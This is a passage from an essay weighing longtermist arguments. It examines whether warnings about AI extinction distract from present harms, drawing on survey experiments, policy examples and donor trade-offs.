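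Someone can accept much of this and still need to compare disasters. A government with a fixed health budget has to decide how much to spend on malaria and how much on preparing for a pandemic. Knowing the history of colonialism will inform that decision but won't settle it. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't rely entirely on future people, since extinction would kill everyone Crary wants to protect.

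She also gives an example of how counting long-term effects can favour the rich. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally give priority to worse-off countries. The argument is disturbing because following it would mean giving less help to the people who need it most, even though its premise is that everyone counts equally. Anyone who relies on expected value must either show that the estimate is wrong or limit such reasoning with a principle of fairness.

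### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that existential risk distracts people from present harms has been most common in debates about AI. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that the editors of *Nature* told people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wanted more discussion of actual risks and how to contain them.

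*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint on a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each sample was balanced by gender and political views. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in content.

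Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, since running many tests will turn up some effects by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
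| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

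The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the complaint, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Calculated from the published statistics, the third experiment's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

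*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, cites the study as proof that the complaint "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also give every danger a rating of ten, without the limits on space and time that force newspapers and parliaments to choose between issues.

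The evidence about policy and money is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks were on subjects related to existential risk. That same week, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. None of this shows how much more that work might have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

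The complaint is more convincing when the same donors choose between causes. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty and farm animals, and some later moved towards existential risk. Bostrom has warned altruists against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", so he wanted them to redirect their money. If the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100, as Thorstad estimates, people lose about 10,000 years of life for each $1 million that a donor takes from those charities. There is no such loss if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on luxuries. The loss falls on people alive now, though it may be worth it if the money noticeably reduces the risk of extinction.

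Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win support, even for work on extreme risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages described threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than when they warned of extinction. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Campaigners who want stricter control of AI might therefore do better to start with the harms voters already recognise. Some laws, such as a duty to test systems before release, could help reduce both these harms and the risk of extinction.
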